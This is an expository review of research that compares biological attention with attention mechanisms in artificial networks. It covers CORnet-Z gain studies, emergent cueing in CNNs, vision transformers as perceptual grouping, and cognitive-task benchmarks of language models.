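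### Which effects of attention improve performance

Artificial networks can help explain biological attention because an experimenter can apply one effect of attention without the others. In the brain, attention raises neurons' gain and also changes their receptive fields, which tend to shrink and shift towards the attended place. These changes occur together, so recordings can't show which one improves performance. Fox, Birman and Gardner (2023) separated them in a network in *Gain, not concomitant changes in spatial receptive field properties, improves task performance*.

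Seven people first looked for an object, such as a Ferris wheel, in a grid of four pictures. To reach a fixed level of sensitivity, they needed to see the grid for 155 milliseconds without a cue and 38 milliseconds with a cue to the correct quarter.

The researchers then gave a similar task to CORnet-Z, a network with four layers modelled on visual areas of the primate brain. They multiplied the signal from the cued quarter by a factor that was largest at the centre and faded towards the edges. With a maximum gain of about 4, the network improved about as much as people did. Its median AUC, the chance that it rates a picture grid containing the object above one without it, rose from 0.71 to 0.80.

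The receptive fields in the network also shrank and shifted without being programmed to. Suppose a unit reads three neighbouring points with strengths of 1, 2 and 1, so its centre is on the middle point. If attention multiplies these strengths by 1, 2 and 4, they become 1, 4 and 4, and the centre moves a third of the way to the next point on the attended side.

Fox and colleagues then built versions of the network with only the shift, only the shrinkage, or only the changed structure of the receptive fields. None of these improved performance, while gain alone did. Applying gain only at the last stage was enough to produce the benefit, and removing it there eliminated it. In this network, gain drove the improvement and the changes in receptive fields were incidental, even though both are established signs of attention in the brain.

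A gain of 4 is much larger than experimenters find in real neurons. Fox and colleagues suggest that the brain amplifies small differences through competition, which CORnet-Z lacks. When they added a competitive step, a gain of 1.1 grew to 1.37 after one layer. They did not use this step in the main experiments, so competition remains a plausible explanation for the difference.

### Cueing effects without an attention mechanism

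Fox and colleagues added attention to a network by hand. In *Emergent neuronal mechanisms mediating covert attention in convolutional neural networks* (2025), Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein analysed networks they had trained without an attention mechanism. The networks had to detect a tilted line on the left or right of an image. A box appeared on one side, and when there was a target, it was inside the box 80% of the time. The networks detected targets better inside the box than outside it, much as people do in Posner's cueing experiment.

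A network can show this effect without processing the boxed side any better. Suppose the evidence on one side makes a target there three times as likely as no target, and the evidence on the other side makes it 0.4 times as likely. A good decision weights each side by the chance that a target would appear there:

| Where the strong evidence is | Combined evidence for a target | Best answer if targets appear on half the trials |
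|---|---|---|
| Inside the box | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 2.48 | Yes |
| Outside the box | 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.92 | No |

The network has equally good information about both sides. It detects more targets inside the box because it has learned how often they appear there.

Srivastava and colleagues characterised all 1.8 million units in ten trained networks. As Chapman and Denison explain, some units in the later layers responded to particular combinations of target and box. When the target appeared outside the box, these units no longer helped, and performance fell. Other units, called "location-opponent" units, were new to researchers. They responded more to a box and target on one side and less on the other.

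The team then looked for the same types in recordings from the superior colliculus of mice. According to UC Santa Barbara's *AI helps explain how covert attention works and uncovers new neuron types*, they found location-opponent neurons and several other predicted types. One type common to the networks combined opposite responses to the box with similar responses to targets on both sides, but the team did not find it in the mouse recordings. The model therefore led to a discovery about neurons, but matching neuron types don't prove that mice detect targets the same way the networks do.

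Chapman and Denison doubt that such learning explains most human attention, because people can follow a new instruction at once and attend to a place without knowing what will appear there. They also describe an experiment that distinguishes between the two explanations. After the display has gone, a second cue shows people exactly which location to judge, so the odds in the table above no longer matter. People still do better at the location they attended to beforehand, which means attention must have affected what they took in. For a network trained on this version, using the first cue would not improve performance unless something limited how much the network could process.

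### A network with feedback

In *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating*, Salehi, Lei and colleagues (2026) built a model that is closer to the brain in two of the respects listed above. It scales signals instead of mixing them, and it uses feedback. One pathway extracts features from an image, and a second combines them with the task to produce attention maps. The model then processes the image again, multiplying the features by these maps. The first pass uses uniform maps, so a researcher can compare the features before and after attention.

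In one test, the model had to detect when a striped patch changed its angle. The table shows how large the change had to be for the model to detect it half the time.

| Condition | Change needed |
|---|---|
| No distracting patches | 7.9° |
| One | 8.8° |
| Three | 9.5° |
| Seven | 10.0° |
| One, with a cue to the right patch | 8.2° |
| One, with a cue to the wrong patch | 10.1° |

Salehi and colleagues compare the last result to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice a conspicuous object because they are concentrating on something else. The comparison is generous, since the model needed a change only about 15% larger than with a neutral cue. The cue was also right on half the training trials, so the model could have learned to weight evidence by location, as the networks of Srivastava and colleagues did.

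The resemblance to neurons is closer. When the model had to follow one of two curves, early units responded more to a curve when it was the target, as neurons do in the visual cortex of monkeys. In later layers, attention multiplied units' responses without changing the angle to which each responded most strongly. But the researchers had built multiplication into the model, so this result is less surprising than it would be in a network that could have learned something else.

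When the model was trained to classify photographs of celebrities by sex, its first pass relied partly on hair colour, which correlates with sex in that dataset. On the second pass, the attention map weakened the signal from the hair and strengthened the signal from the face, and accuracy improved. In this architecture, a low value on the attention map weakens the features at that location for the next stage, so the map is better evidence of focus than a transformer's attention weights. However, it doesn't show which of the strengthened features affect the answer.

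The model has to learn from labels and, for some tasks, from outlines of the correct object. Its training method has no known equivalent in the brain, and it can't make eye movements. Salehi and colleagues present the model as a tool for studying attention, and it should not count as proof of how attention works in the brain.

### Grouping or attention

In *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* (2023), Mehrani and Tsotsos argue that the transformer's attention mechanism is misnamed. Perceptual grouping is the process by which people see separate parts of an image as belonging together, for example because the parts have the same colour.

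A person looking at an image of eight green patches and one red one would notice the red patch first, but an attention head that matches patches by colour can give it the least attention. Suppose the head gives a match score of 2 to patches of the same colour and 0 to patches of different colours. Each green patch then gives 0.12 of its attention to every green patch, including itself, and 0.02 to the red one. The red patch gives itself 0.48. In total, across all nine patches, the red patch gets 0.61 and each green patch gets 1.05.

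Other work supports the grouping interpretation for images. *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023) reports that in vision transformers trained without labels, the patches most similar to a given patch are likely to belong to the same object. *Perceptual Group Tokenizer* (2023) describes a vision network built entirely from grouping operations and argues that self-attention can emerge in it as a special case.

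Grouping doesn't describe every attention head. Because separate matrices produce queries and keys, a head can match things that aren't alike. In GPT-2 Small, the name mover heads attend from the end of the sentence to "Mary" because other heads make them attend less to "John", which is selection for a task. Grouping and attention also work together in people, who tend to attend to whole objects. "Grouping, not attention" is a useful correction when reading image heatmaps, but it is too broad a description of transformers.

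### Interference and working memory in language models

Psychologists also test attention by adding information that people must ignore. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word such as "red". In the flanker task, they respond to a central symbol and ignore its neighbours. In the n-back task, they see letters one at a time and say whether each matches the letter a fixed number of steps earlier.

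In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of these and other tasks to 54 models with public weights and compared the results with published human data.

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop: extra errors when word and colour conflict | 5.1 points | 37.1 points |
| Flanker: extra errors when neighbours conflict | 5.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Go/no-go: responses to a signal that means "don't respond" | 21.4% | 25.4% |
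| 2-back: ordinary non-matching letters called a match | 7.1% | 32.8% |

The differences in the flanker and go/no-go tasks could be due to chance, but those in the other two tasks are large. On Stroop trials with a conflict, the models answered with the distracting word 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Larger models did not consistently perform more like people across the tasks.

These results show that many models are bad at ignoring irrelevant text, but not that they have a weaker form of human attention. People do the Stroop task under time pressure and have to overcome the habit of reading, whereas the models had no time limit and received both the colour and the word as text. The averages also may not apply to reasoning models. Only three of the 54 models reasoned before answering, and they were the only ones better than people at telling real matches from lures on the 2-back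 task.

How much neighbouring items interfere also depends on the details of the task. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) reports a flanker test in which models had to remember which letters went with which of two keys. The models were almost perfect when the neighbouring letters called for the same key as the central one, but only 40% to 60% correct when the neighbours called for the other key. Hou and colleagues used arrows, which need no such rule, and found much less interference.

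Distracting information can also come from training. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) reports that when a prompt gave a familiar word a new meaning, the old meaning interfered. This happened in 71% to 95% of observations for four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The interference, measured in log-probability, was more than three times as large when the new meaning was arbitrary as when it was the opposite of the old one. No token in the prompt carries the old meaning separately, so an attention head couldn't avoid this distraction just by giving some position a low weight.

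A model may also fail because it is doing a different task. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) responded to a claim that GPT-3.5 had a working memory of about three items, like people. In its experiments, models had to name the earlier letter before comparing it with the current one. On the 2-back task, Qwen 1.5 14B named the right letter only 9% of the time. Even after seeing a worked example, it almost always named the letter one step back, as if doing the 1-back task. Llama 3.1 70B named the right letter 99% of the time on the 2-back task and 57% of the time when it had to go ten steps back. A low score therefore doesn't measure capacity unless the model has understood the instructions.

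### A model of one's own attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory also distinguishes having attention from representing it. The theory holds that the brain controls its attention and predicts other people using a simplified model of its own attention, much like the model it keeps of the body's position. According to the theory, conscious experience depends on what the model of attention contains. A transformer computes attention weights, but this alone doesn't give it a representation of what it is attending to.

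*Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* (Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers gave artificial agents a model of attention. In some, the agents received a direct signal of their own attention and that of other agents. The agents cooperated better, and in a study by Premakumar and colleagues they also became easier for others to predict. These results suggest that a model of attention is useful. Critics object that a useful control mechanism doesn't explain why there is any experience, and some, such as Anil Seth, think consciousness may depend on properties of living things. Normandale and colleagues don't claim that modelling attention is enough for experience.

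A proposed test could settle whether a model's reports about its priorities depend on its internal state or only repeat the way people talk about attention. Researchers would look for an internal variable that seems to represent the model's attention, change it, and check whether both the priorities and the reports change as predicted.

### Reading a weight as a sign of focus

Hu and Lewis also measured attention weights during the 2-back task, where the right source is known. For each head, they averaged the weight on the correct earlier letter when the model named that letter. The table shows the result for the head with the highest average in each model.

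| Model | Named the right letter | Highest average weight on the right letter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 9% | 39% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 81% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | 9% |

Within each family, the better model gave the right letter more weight, but this pattern did not hold across families. In the most accurate model, no head gave the right letter more than 9% of its attention, while one head in the least accurate model gave it 39%. Hu and Lewis can't explain the difference. Llama's heads may send most of their weight to a sink, with the retrieval spread across several heads, or the letter may reach the answer through other tokens. Since Hu and Lewis did not intervene on the heads, the table doesn't show which weights affected the answer.

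In a model with thousands of attention heads, a weight of 9% in one head may be enough for a task, although a person who gave something 9% of their attention would seem distracted. Comparing a head's weights with its weights on other inputs is therefore safer than comparing them with another model's weights or with an idea of what concentration should look like.

A loan officer who never looks at the postcode on a form doesn't know what it is, and one who stares at it has surely read it. But an auditor can't use the weight that one attention head gives the postcode to determine whether the bank's lending model has information about it.
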